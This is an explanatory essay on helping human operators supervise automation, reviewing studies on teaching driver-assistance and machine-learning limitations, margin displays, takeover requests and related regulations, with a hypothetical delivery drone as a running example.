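A car's manual may list dozens of limitations, and few people will remember them all. An alternative is to teach drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, whatever the system's weaknesses are. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared a video that taught limitations with one that taught this responsibility. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) Sixty-one people watched 16 dashcam clips, eight of which called for the driver to intervene, and said for each whether they would. They did this before the video, just after it and again at least four weeks later.

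The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew the limits or told the two kinds of clip apart. The video about limitations made people more inclined to intervene, even in clips where the system would have handled the situation. Extra caution is a poor substitute for knowing the limits. A remote pilot who refuses every automatic landing above 5 m/s will never break the 10 m/s limit, but has not learned where the risk begins. The extra caution had disappeared by the follow-up.

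*Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) reports interviews and open-ended answers from the same experiment. Two newcomers who had watched the limitations video said they would not use the systems because there were too many limits and the benefits were unclear. At the follow-up, only three participants had encountered any of the limitations they had learned about.

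DeGuzman then tested 40 drivers in a simulator. One group watched the limitations video, one watched the responsibility video and one had no training. Every car had an attention monitor that alerted drivers who looked away too long. Before any sign of trouble was visible, the responsibility group took 75% fewer glances of three seconds or more at a side task than the untrained group, and 65% fewer than the limitations group. When they took over, they did so earlier than the other two groups. The limitations group did not do measurably better than the untrained group.

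These results favour teaching responsibility, but the groups were small, DeGuzman compared many measures, and the test came soon after the training. Training did not affect how often drivers took over or the smallest gap they left to the vehicle ahead, so there is no direct evidence that reacting earlier made anyone safer. The responsibility video also included two example scenarios, and some of its benefits appeared only in the kind of event the videos had covered. DeGuzman suggests combining both approaches, citing another simulator study in which drivers who learned only about limits were more likely not to use cruise control than drivers who also learned about their role.

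A combination makes even more sense for the drone. A driver can follow the advice to always watch the road, but a pilot with five drones has to choose which descent to watch, and needs to know the controller's limits to make that choice.

### Describing a model's weak spots

Engineers can usually trace a limitation of conventional cruise control to a sensor, but the weak spots of a machine-learning model often become apparent only from its errors. Several research teams have tried describing these weak spots to users. Their experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and involve people labelling pictures or texts. The models are now out of date, but the findings about people are probably less so.

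In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) recruited 225 online workers to pick out fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's suggestions. A third group also saw a warning whenever an item belonged to a type that the AI handled badly, for example that the AI was 20% accurate for that type. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could fix its accuracy at 95% for ordinary items and at 40% and 20% for the two types it handled badly.

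People who saw the AI's suggestions with warnings did better than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. They did not score significantly higher overall on any task than people who saw the suggestions without warnings. The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI's mistakes in only one of the six weak groups, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who knew that the AI confused the two birds could look again and tell them apart. A warning about fake reviews helped less, because people could not tell who had written a review either. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a description should be simple, cover only common or serious weaknesses, and tell people both whether and how to override the AI.

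People can also learn an AI's weak spots from examples. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a course in which the user tries a picture, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then reads a rule covering similar pictures. An algorithm finds groups of similar pictures by searching for regions of the data where always using the AI, or always ignoring it, would most reduce errors. A language model then drafts a description of each group. The algorithm looks for pictures that the description wrongly fits or wrongly leaves out, and the language model revises it. One group was empty motorways at night. The first draft did not mention that they were empty, because the picture captions mentioned cars only when they were present. Someone describing a drone's training data could easily make the same mistake by listing the landing pads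 it contains without noticing that none is wet.

An automatically discovered group may also miss the real weakness. In a test on road pictures with planted weak spots, the discovered groups scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Experts still need to check that a rule makes sense before it reaches a pilot.

Before this course, users see a one-page card. For an AI that finds traffic lights in blurred pictures, the card gives the source of the training data (New York and the San Francisco Bay Area), the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%), and the accuracy for certain types of picture. With one to four traffic lights in view, accuracy falls to 62%, which gives users a reason to look again. The place names are harder to use because users have to guess which features of other cities would matter. DeGuzman cites a similar result from driving, where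 explaining how a system worked did not help people identify when they had to take over. Operators need to know how training coverage affects performance more than they need a description of the data.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) reports that only about half of the people who completed teaching with carefully chosen examples could correctly say where the AI went wrong. Those who answered correctly also performed better. A briefing should therefore state outright where the controller goes wrong and use examples to illustrate it.

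### Telling people or locking the function

If operators forget limits or fail to act on them, designers could prevent them from using the system outside those limits. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has argued for this since a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the manual, the steering function was meant for limited-access roads, but the car let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In its 2017 report, the NTSB found that this design contributed to the driver's overreliance on the system and recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

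A Tesla on Autopilot hit another crossing lorry at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, again killing the driver. Tesla argued that such operating limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is suitable. The NTSB disagreed. DeGuzman notes that in 2020 it also called for all new cars that combine adaptive cruise control with lane keeping to have driver monitoring designed to account for "foreseeable misuse".

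Tesla's argument has some merit, because an attentive driver can see things that a map or a sensor misses, and a function that has been locked out may be the safest one available in an emergency. But it depends on drivers knowing the limits and acting on them, and the test-track crashes are evidence against relying on that. A lock works even if the driver forgets the limits. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, works only on roads that the company has mapped.

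A lock does depend on measurement. Suppose the drone's wind sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If the designers want it to miss a true wind of 10 m/s no more than one time in twenty, the lock has to act at a reading of

10 − 1.645 × 1 ≈ 8.4 m/s

It will then block many landings between 8.4 and 10 m/s that the manual permits. Once pilots know that a lock prevents launches in too much wind, some may also assume that any landing the drone allows is safe, although the drone cannot check for standing water.

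A sensible design for the drone enforces the limits it can check in advance and explains the rest to the pilot. The pilot enters the parcel's weight, the software looks up the wind forecast, and automatic landing stays unavailable if the combination exceeds the limit. The pilot can still land by hand. Once a descent has begun, a sudden shutdown could be more dangerous than the wind, so the drone should stop and hover instead.

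### What European rules ask for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also include relevant information about the training, validation and test data. The instructions go to the "deployer", which here would be the delivery company, so someone still has to adapt them for pilots.

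The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so companies need to check which date applies. Article 13 does not bind drone makers directly, because the Act leaves unmanned aircraft to aviation law. However, the Commission must take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

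EASA's concept paper comes closer to the pilot's needs. In it, EASA expects training and instructions to include procedures for acting on the results of the ODD and confidence monitors, and asks organisations to adapt their training to the particular features of AI.

### How to write the briefing

A company could prepare the drone's briefing as follows.

1. List the decisions the pilot makes: whether to use automatic landing, which descent to watch and when to stop one. Leave out anything that affects none of them. The number of simulated landings and the coverage percentage belong in a technical document.

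2. Collect the limits for the whole drone and for the learned controller, along with the gaps in the training data, and keep the strictest rule for each condition. Some warnings then become unnecessary. The controller has had little practice with parcels over 1.6 kg in wind above 8 m/s, but the weight rule already stops a 1.6 kg parcel at 7.6 m/s.

3. Translate each limit into something the pilot can observe, and ask when else the same condition occurs. The gap in strong wind and poor light became a rule about the last hour of daylight. The light can be just as poor after sunrise, so the rule should cover both.

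4. Simplify the combinations. Between 1 and 2 kg, the wind limit falls steadily from 10 to 6 m/s, which means a calculation for every parcel. Two steps are easier: 8 m/s for parcels up to 1.5 kg and 6 m/s for heavier ones. On a chart of wind against weight, the exact rule permits an area of 18 and the steps permit 17, so the simpler version gives up about 6% of the permitted combinations.

5. Separate limitations from demonstrated values, as aircraft manuals do for crosswind. Since pilots confuse the two even there, attach a different action to each. Beyond a limitation, the pilot must not use automatic landing. Beyond a demonstrated value, the pilot may use it but has to watch the whole descent.

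6. Describe what the drone does when conditions go beyond a limit, and which problems it will not notice. A pilot who has read only "maximum 10 m/s" may reasonably expect the drone to protect itself from everything else.

7. Put the software version on the card and check every line again after retraining. Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing one weakness in a model can create others, and that new descriptions can prepare users for the changes.

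A demonstrated value needs its combinations too. Suppose the real test flights reached 7 m/s only with parcels up to 1 kg, and 5 m/s with heavier ones. The card might then look like this, with all figures invented:

| Automatic landing, version 4.2 | |
|---|---|
| Your job | Decide whether to use it, and stop any descent that looks wrong. At 4 metres, touchdown may be only 8 seconds away. |
| Wind limit, parcel up to 1 kg | 10 m/s. Within an hour of sunrise or sunset: 8 m/s. |
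| Wind limit, parcel over 1 kg and up to 1.5 kg | 8 m/s |
| Wind limit, parcel over 1.5 kg and up to 2 kg | 6 m/s |
| Which wind to use | The forecast average or the roof sensor, whichever is higher. Ignore sensor readings more than 5 minutes old. |
| Do not use it | With parcels over 2 kg, in visibility under 1 km, before half an hour after sunrise, after half an hour before sunset, or with standing water on the pad. |
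| Demonstrated in real flights (not a limit) | 7 m/s with parcels up to 1 kg, 5 m/s with heavier parcels. Above these values the evidence is from simulation only, so watch the whole descent. |
| If the wind passes the limit during descent | The drone stops and hovers. Land by hand or send it home. |
| What the drone will not notice | Water on the pad, or contents that have shifted in the parcel. Look at the pad on the video, and use the packing insert. |

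A pilot can immediately see from this card that automatic landing is not allowed with a 1.8 kg parcel and a forecast wind of 9 m/s. Automatic landing with a 1.2 kg parcel in a 6 m/s wind is allowed but outside the demonstrated range, so that is the descent to watch if five drones are landing at once.

The pilot should also practise with the card by accepting or refusing sample flights and getting immediate feedback, which improved knowledge the most in the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People forget limits they never encounter, so the company could repeat a line of the card when it becomes relevant. For example, a reminder of the 8 m/s rule would probably work better on the first windy evening of autumn than in an annual refresher course in June.

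## Showing the remaining margin during operation

A briefing card gives the remote pilot fixed limits, but the wind and the light keep changing after take-off. A margin display continuously shows how much room is left before conditions cross those limits, whereas an alert appears only when something has gone wrong or is about to. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) favour continuous information because operators can watch the automation in ordinary conditions, learn what normal looks like and recognise trouble sooner. They report that people who prefer alerts argue that a constantly changing display distracts the operator from the main task.

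### Four kinds of display

For the delivery drone, a margin display could take any of these forms:

| Display | Example | What the pilot still has to work out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map or timeline of availability | Automatic landing on this roof is available until 16:40 | Whether something the map leaves out, such as a wet pad, rules out this landing | "Available" looks like "safe", and the forecast behind the map may be old |
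| Distance or time to the boundary | 2 m/s or 4 minutes left | Whether that is enough to finish the landing | It covers only measured conditions, and one gust can use up the whole margin |
| Confidence level | Pad found, confidence 0.93 | What the number refers to, and how low is too low | A network can be confident and wrong |
| Similarity to the training data | Picture scores 95 out of 100 | Whether the unfamiliar part of the picture matters for landing | A slightly unfamiliar picture can score as high as a familiar one |

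Operators can easily confuse a confidence level with a similarity score, and researchers have used "confidence" for both. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) surveyed the information that AI systems give their human supervisors in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*. In one paper they reviewed, "confidence" meant how often the system had been right, and in another it meant how closely the current case matched the training data. They advise treating high confidence as useless if the input is probably out-of-distribution, like the drone's picture of a glass roof. The pilot cannot recognise such a picture from a display that shows only the confidence level.

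Similarity scores can stay high when the input is only slightly unfamiliar. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) describes a score from 0 to 100 based on the output of out-of-distribution detectors, scaled so that 95% of familiar inputs scored at least 90. The paper's skin-lesion model was right on 92% of familiar test images but on only 74% of images from another collection. The better of the two detectors behind the score flagged about a quarter of that second collection, so roughly three-quarters of its images would have scored 90 or more. These models are old, but simulated lander tests by Mittag and colleagues showed in 2026 that slight changes are still hard to detect.

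A similarity display can also be a picture instead of a number. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), lay people saw a map of the inputs to a model that reads handwritten digits. Dark blue areas meant that the model was certain, light blue that it was uncertain, and white that there were no data for a conclusion. A single score would merge uncertainty and missing data, which need different responses in the drone example. Hovering for a second look might resolve an uncertain picture, but it cannot make up for missing training.

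### Why time left can be more useful than distance left

Suppose the wind at a pad is 6 m/s and rising by 0.5 m/s each minute. With the limits from the briefing card, the same reading means different things for different flights:

| Flight | Wind limit | Distance left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg parcel at midday | 10 m/s | 4 m/s | 8 minutes |
| 1 kg parcel within an hour of sunset | 8 m/s | 2 m/s | 4 minutes |
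| 1.8 kg parcel at midday | 6 m/s | None | None |

The time left is

T = (L − w) / r

where L is the limit, w the current wind and r the rate at which the wind is rising. A pilot who sees only "6 m/s" has to remember the right limit, subtract, estimate the trend and divide, possibly for five drones at once. Distance left saves the pilot the first two steps, and time left saves all four.

The limit can also change during the flight. If the last hour before sunset begins in five minutes, the limit for the 1 kg parcel will drop from 10 to 8 m/s at that point. The wind will have reached 8.5 m/s by then, so the pilot has five minutes left, although the formula gives eight. The software should therefore find the first moment when the predicted wind exceeds the limit that applies then.

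Noisy measurements make the predicted time left uncertain. If a roof sensor reports once a minute with random errors of 1 m/s (one standard deviation), the 11 readings taken over ten minutes would put the rate of rise between about 0.31 and 0.69 m/s per minute, with 95% confidence. The midday flight would then have between 6 and 13 minutes left, even if the current wind were known exactly. A cautious display would show 6. The time left also gives no warning of a sudden change, because in steady wind T stays infinite until the gust front arrives. The pilot therefore needs to see the distance to the limit as well, since a margin of 4 m/s can absorb a larger gust than a margin of 1 m/s.

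People seem to find time easier to use than distance. Richardson and colleagues (2018) showed truck drivers how much longer automated driving would remain available. Danner and colleagues (2023) report in *The effects of displaying availability sections of an automated driving function* that the drivers rated the display more useful when it gave minutes rather than kilometres. Holländer and Pfleging (2018) found that drivers rated a shrinking time bar more usable than a countdown. Both results are ratings by drivers using conventional automation, so they are weak evidence about safety.

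A separate symbol for the uncertainty in the time estimate may not be worth adding. In *Development of an HMI Concept to Communicate the Availability*, a thesis on displays for automated cars, Danner (2025) tested such a symbol, a set of bars like those for phone reception, with 32 people in a simulator. The estimated time left sometimes jumped, for example from five minutes to two. The bars made no measurable difference to acceptance, usability or frustration, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the display without them. Only half noticed the jumps, although a yellow notice accompanied each one. The participants were busy with a phone or tablet and had little to lose from a wrong estimate, so a pilot might pay more attention. Still, a single cautious figure seems a better choice for the drone than an optimistic one with a warning symbol.

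### Effects on taking over

Seppelt and Lee tested a distance display for adaptive cruise control with 24 drivers in a simulator. The cruise control was conventional automation with a known limit, since it could use only about a third of the car's braking power. The display was a yellow shape that moved and changed size with the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed and the time to a collision. Dashed lines marked where the cruise control would reach its limit. The experimenters told the drivers that the shape conveyed speed and distance, but not what the lines meant.

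On two of the drives, the vehicle ahead braked in heavy traffic, sometimes harder than the cruise control could. Drivers without the display took longer to brake as these events became more severe and had five collisions. Drivers with the display took about the same time to brake at every level of severity and had no collisions. They also switched the cruise control off before they had to.

The display produced no measurable benefit in rain, where the radar briefly lost the vehicle ahead and the shape faded to grey and froze. This result is inconclusive because most drivers had already stopped relying on the cruise control in rain and so experienced few failures. The rain test is probably more relevant to a learned controller, because the problem was poor sensing rather than a known physical limit.

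Part of the display's benefit in traffic may have been unrelated to understanding the automation. The display also helped people keep a steady gap when they drove manually, and drivers earned a bonus for keeping that gap. Seppelt and Lee suggest that "informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers", but they compared their display with no display, not with a warning.

Ebadi (2020), in *Improving Drivers' Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, compared the effects of a display and a warning. In a simulator, 42 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. One group's dashboard had only a blue light to show that the automation was on. A second group also got a message to take control, five seconds before a hazard. A third group got the message and, eight seconds before the hazard, an icon showing what lay ahead, such as a curve, a junction or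 an object on the road. On average, drivers with only the blue light took control 1.5 seconds before the hazard, those with the message 4.1 seconds before, and those with the message and icons 6.4 seconds before.

Those extra 2.3 seconds are valuable, but earlier notice alone could account for them, because the icon came three seconds before the message. A message at eight seconds might have worked just as well. At another junction in the study, which had an icon but no message, about 36% of the drivers with icons took control, and nobody in the other groups did. No hazard appeared, so taking control made no difference to the outcome, but the drivers could not have known that. Most people evidently did not treat information about the road ahead as a reason to act, even when it got their attention.

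*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes the aviation experiment closest to a learned controller. It tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, the kind of figure a manual would give. The other half saw continual updates of the aid's confidence and had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

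Cancro and colleagues describe this "confidence" as a measure of how closely the current situation matched the training data. The study therefore supports showing pilots a similarity score as well as an average success rate. But the aid only gave advice, so the pilots were already flying the aircraft themselves. A remote pilot with five drones would first have to notice the change and find the right video feed.

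### Effects on attention and other tasks

Most people who use automation want to do something else at the same time, and availability displays help them plan it. In a study by Danner and colleagues, 54 people drove a simulated motorway for about 52 minutes, and the car drove itself for 34 of those minutes. During the automated stretches, they earned points only for tasks they finished, such as watching videos and answering quizzes. Everyone could see how long the current automated stretch would last. One group also saw every later stretch on a time bar, and another saw the stretches on a map.

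People with either overview averaged 269 of a possible 340 points, compared with 226 for the others. They also rated the automated system slightly higher, at 1.38 instead of 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Workload and usability ratings did not change, and the bar and the map did about equally well. The higher scores are evidence of better planning, but the study did not measure takeovers or where people looked, so it does not show that driving was safer. Audi paid for the research, and the tasks suited a display that helps people plan.

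Another simulator study in Danner's thesis comes closer to measuring calibrated reliance. Thirty-three people wanted to watch whole videos without interruption. The automation became available six times during each drive, and the right choice was to switch it on only if there was time to finish a video. People chose correctly 44% of the time without advance information, 74% when the display gave the available time beforehand, and 82% when it did so in more personal wording. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The drone's pilot makes a similar but higher-stakes choice before each descent.

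In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), seven bars on a car's instrument panel showed how certain the automation was. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues) reports that drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, but took over control faster. The time drivers spend watching the road is therefore a poor guide to how well they will take over.

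Kunze and colleagues tested a different display in a simulator, with 34 drivers. A stylised heart on the instrument panel beat 50 times a minute in clear air and up to 140 times in thick fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second when the rate increased. The drivers searched for shapes on a tablet during a 20-minute drive, and the automation failed once, at the end. Drivers who saw the heartbeat adjusted where they looked according to the level of uncertainty, and they took over more safely. They also reported a higher workload and did worse on the tablet task.

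The two experiments therefore had similar results for takeovers but differed on how much the display interfered with other tasks. A beating-heart display may need more watching than a row of bars, though the tasks and driving conditions also differed. In a car, looking at any display means looking away from the road. A remote pilot already works at a screen, so a margin display next to the video should distract less, unless the pilot has to watch several of them.

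### Effects on stated trust

Showing operators when a system is uncertain does not necessarily reduce their trust in it. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a symbol of an uncertain face whenever the simulated automation was in an unclear situation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also knew more about the system's fallibility and rated the system higher on trust and acceptance.

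Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. McGuirl and Sarter asked pilots to estimate the aid's accuracy, which is more informative than a simple trust rating because the estimate can be compared with a correct value. Pilots who saw updated confidence information gave more precise estimates.

Trust can also change much more than decisions do. Park and colleagues showed 192 online participants simulated results from health tools that analysed skin pictures, lung sounds or movement, with and without the similarity score. Participants trusted results with high scores more and results with low scores less. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum), the score's effect on trust was 0.39 and its effect on willingness to make a medical decision was 0.18. The participants faced no consequences and knew the data were not their own.

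The same study also tested whether people learned which inputs suited the tools. After seeing the scores, participants picked the suitable inputs out of five examples. The measure was the number of correct picks divided by the number of examples that were picked or suitable. Someone who picked all three suitable examples and one unsuitable one would get 3/4. The average was 0.75 for pictures, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement graphs. Participants did not do this task before seeing the scores, so it is unclear how much the scores taught them. People can tell without help that a holiday photo is unsuitable for a skin-cancer test. The results still suggest that a score works best alongside an input people can interpret themselves, such as the drone's video.

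### When people watch the display instead of the drone

A common objection to margin displays is that people stop watching the system and wait for the display to change. The drivers in Helldin's experiment did look away for longer, but this did them no harm because the bars reflected the trouble that was coming. Kunze and colleagues likewise calculated the heart rate directly from the visibility, so it always reflected the fog. A real monitor fails to detect some problems, and a pilot who has stopped watching the system will miss them too.

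*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment with another icing aid, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display, which recommended an action. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. This is a reason to show the drone's pilot "2 m/s left" and not just "continue".

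How much this objection matters depends on what the pilot would have noticed without the display. Suppose a pilot who watches a single drone notices 60% of problems on the video. With a margin display, the pilot notices 90% of the problems it shows but only 30% of the others, because of looking at the video less. If the display shows a share c of all problems, the pilot notices

0.9c + 0.3(1 − c)

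of them in total. This exceeds 60% only if c is above one half. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues combined caught about half of the network's errors, so a display based on monitors like those would bring this pilot no benefit.

A pilot with five drones notices fewer problems without the display than a pilot with one. If the pilot with five looks at one feed at a time, that might be only 20% of problems. If the display then reduces this to 10% for the problems it does not show, it still helps overall as long as it shows more than one problem in eight. All these percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the same display could hinder a pilot with one drone and help a pilot with five.

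Designers can reduce the risk by repeating, next to the margin, the briefing card's list of things the drone will not detect. They can also monitor the operator instead of showing everything all the time. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose checking people's behaviour for signs that they trust a system too much or too little, and giving them a cue only then. The drone's software could give such a cue if a pilot had not opened a video feed during the last ten descents.

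Training can cover some problems that no display will show. Ebadi developed a computer-based course for situations that the car's automation cannot detect. Drivers made a mistake in a simulated situation, learned how to avoid it, and practised until they had mastered it. In a later simulator test, they took control more successfully than drivers who had read a manual or taken an unrelated course. The result was better than Zhang and colleagues got from their training, possibly because Ebadi's drivers had experienced the mistake themselves.

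### A display for several drones

A pilot who supervises several drones mainly needs to know which one to look at. The display could compare the time left before each drone reaches its limit with the time it needs to land. With daytime limits and invented figures, it might look like this:

| Drone | Parcel | Wind at the pad | Time until limit | Time until touchdown | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
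| D | 0.5 kg | No reading | Unknown | 5 min | Unknown |
| B | 1.2 kg | 6 m/s, rising 0.5 m/s per minute | 4 min | 3 min 50 s | 10 s |
| A | 0.8 kg | 7 m/s, rising 0.5 m/s per minute | 6 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| C | 1.8 kg | 4 m/s, steady | None predicted | 1 min | Ample |

Drone B is the urgent case, because its heavier parcel lowers the limit to 8 m/s and it still has a long way to fly. With only ten seconds to spare, the pilot should probably divert it now, while it is still high above the roofs. A display of wind speeds alone would draw the pilot's attention to drone A first, because it has the strongest wind.

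Drone D is at the top because a reading is missing, so its margin is unknown and could be zero. Putting it at the bottom, or showing the last known value in green, would make it easy for the pilot to forget about it. Drone C has plenty of time, but its wind is only 2 m/s below the limit for its parcel, so one strong gust could still end the landing.

The display should also mark any landing that exceeds the card's demonstrated values, however much time it has to spare. Drone A's landing should be marked because the wind will have reached about 8 m/s by touchdown.

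## Signalling that a limit has been crossed and handing over control

A margin display helps only while the pilot is looking at it. When conditions cross a limit, a signal has to get the pilot's attention, and the drone has to behave sensibly until the pilot responds. Designers have to choose the signal and the drone's behavior in advance, based mainly on how much time is left and how likely the monitor is to be right.

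### Five possible responses

At an ODD exit, designers have five basic options, which they can combine:

- Inform the pilot with a message that needs no immediate action.
- Warn the pilot with a sound as well, while the automation carries on.
- Request a takeover, so that the pilot flies the rest of the landing by hand.
- Restrict the function, for instance by allowing the drone to hover but not to descend.
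- Start the fallback without waiting for the pilot.

When conditions approach a limit slowly and predictably, the software can use the mildest responses. If the wind at a landing pad is rising by 0.5 m/s each minute, the software can warn the pilot several minutes ahead, while the drone is still high above the roofs. It can also block any descent that would end after the wind reaches the limit. Waiting until the limit is crossed to request a takeover would be worse, because the pilot would have to land by hand in the strongest wind of the flight.

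After a sudden exit from its operating limits, the drone should start the fallback before asking the pilot to take over. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites driving research in which people took about 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request and another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control. A drone descending at half a metre per second drops 17.5 to 20 metres in those 35 to 40 seconds. Remote pilots may be quicker than drivers, but a drone four metres above its pad would probably land before the pilot was ready.

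Hovering removes most of this time pressure but uses some battery. Cars have no equivalent, because stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. But the hover must not depend on whatever has just stopped working. If the camera picture has gone dark, the drone needs satellite positioning and motion sensors to hold its place.

An unfamiliar input is harder to deal with, because the monitor cannot determine whether the controller would land badly. If the drone only warns the pilot, it keeps descending while the pilot investigates. If it requests a takeover, the pilot will land many drones by hand that would have landed well on their own. The drone should therefore hover and prompt the pilot to look at the picture.

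### What the signal should say

*Human Machine Interface with Driver in Highly Automated Driving (Fourth Report)* (Ohtani, Egami and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator test from the Japan Automobile Research Institute. Thirty drivers were busy with another task when the car approached the end of its operational design domain (ODD), and they had 15 seconds to take over. The researchers compared five visual messages: a figure with no text, "Please Take-Over", "Highway Exit", "Automated Drive OFF", and "Automated Drive OFF" with a request to take over. With the figure alone or "Highway Exit", drivers stayed more absorbed in their other task and the car moved further sideways.

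"Highway Exit" gives the reason for the takeover but not what the driver should do. The three messages that did better named the action or indicated that the automation was switching off. A description alone can still work if it directs people where to look. Matsuo and colleagues cite an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which "crosswalk ahead" seemed to help drivers avoid crashes more than "take over control" did.

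Matsuo and colleagues tested the effect of adding a reason to the instruction. Their 45 drivers, aged 22 to 28, first read a manual for a simulated automated car that could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog with visibility under 40 metres. The manual listed these limits and others that never came up, such as icy roads. The drivers then went through 13 situations, and in eight of them the car requested a takeover 10 seconds before it reached a limit. Fog and a curve often appeared together when only one was beyond the car's limit, so drivers could easily mistake the cause of a request.

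One group of 15 drivers heard only "Take over!", repeated once. Another group also heard what had triggered the request, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The remaining 15 drivers heard the trigger and then, five seconds after they switched the automation back on, a ten-second explanation. For fog, the explanation was that the car had difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility was 40 metres or less.

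In the fourteenth situation, the automation switched itself off as the car approached a sharp curve, without issuing a takeover request. A driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

| What drivers had heard before | Median score on a test of the limits | Took over before the automation switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" | 9 out of 13 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
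| The trigger | 12 out of 13 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| The trigger, then the reason | 13 out of 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Naming the trigger taught drivers the limits but had little effect on crashes. *Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with 17 drivers. The median comprehension score was 12 for drivers who heard the trigger and 8 for those who didn't, while 3 of the 9 who heard it crashed, compared with 4 of the 8 who didn't. Across the two experiments, 9 of 24 drivers who heard only the trigger crashed, compared with 11 of 23 who heard neither the trigger nor the reason.

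The explanation afterwards seems to have helped much more, and it did not measurably increase workload. But the groups were small, and the difference in takeover timing between drivers who heard the reason and those who heard only the trigger could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The drivers also had no other task. Those with higher test scores tended to take over earlier, but the correlation was only 0.35. This fits the evidence from driver training that people can know a limit without acting on it.

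### Whether a reason helps with later limits

The 2026 experiment tested drivers only on limits they had already encountered. The final curve had the same 150-metre radius as one they had driven four situations earlier, and the written test repeated the 13 practice situations. It is therefore unclear whether drivers who had learned why fog was a problem would also expect trouble in heavy snow.

They might, because snow hides lanes and vehicles too. But the explanations also repeated the numerical limits, four times for fog and four times for curves, so the drivers may simply have benefited from hearing the numbers again. To find out, researchers would need a group that heard the numbers without the reasons, and a test with a new condition.

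If reasons do carry over to other situations, their wording will matter. Telling a remote pilot that "the controller loses the pad when the picture blurs" could prepare them for gusts, dusk and vibration, while "too windy" would prepare them only for wind. A more general reason is also easier to get wrong. A monitor can detect that the picture was darker than the limit, but not whether the darkness would have caused a bad landing.

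The problem grows when a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation, Japan raised it in October in a paper on driving systems of this kind. The paper's concerns include that it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions and hard to find the root cause of an accident. For these systems, a takeover message should probably state what the monitor measured and not describe what the network was doing.

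### What the rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads. It calls a takeover request a transition demand and distinguishes planned from unplanned events. For a planned event, such as the car's motorway exit, the request must come early enough that the car could still stop beforehand if the driver did nothing. The car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins this stop, and it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it keeps its speed v until then, the request has to come at least this far ahead:

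d = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, that is 361 + 163 = 524 metres.

For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or roadworks, the system must issue the takeover request as soon as it detects the event. The automation keeps driving during the handover. The driver must get a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and the signal must escalate within four seconds. The car may begin stopping immediately after a severe failure. It can also slow down in poor visibility, which restricts the function instead of handing over control.

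The message must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, but explanatory text is optional. The figure without text did badly in the Japanese test, although the regulation's picture may work better because it comes with a sound or vibration. The car must also record whether a planned event, an unplanned event or a failure caused the request, but it doesn't have to tell the driver. Telling the driver would be a small change. However, "unplanned event" is too vague to teach anyone a limit, so the message would have to give the specific cause, such as fog.

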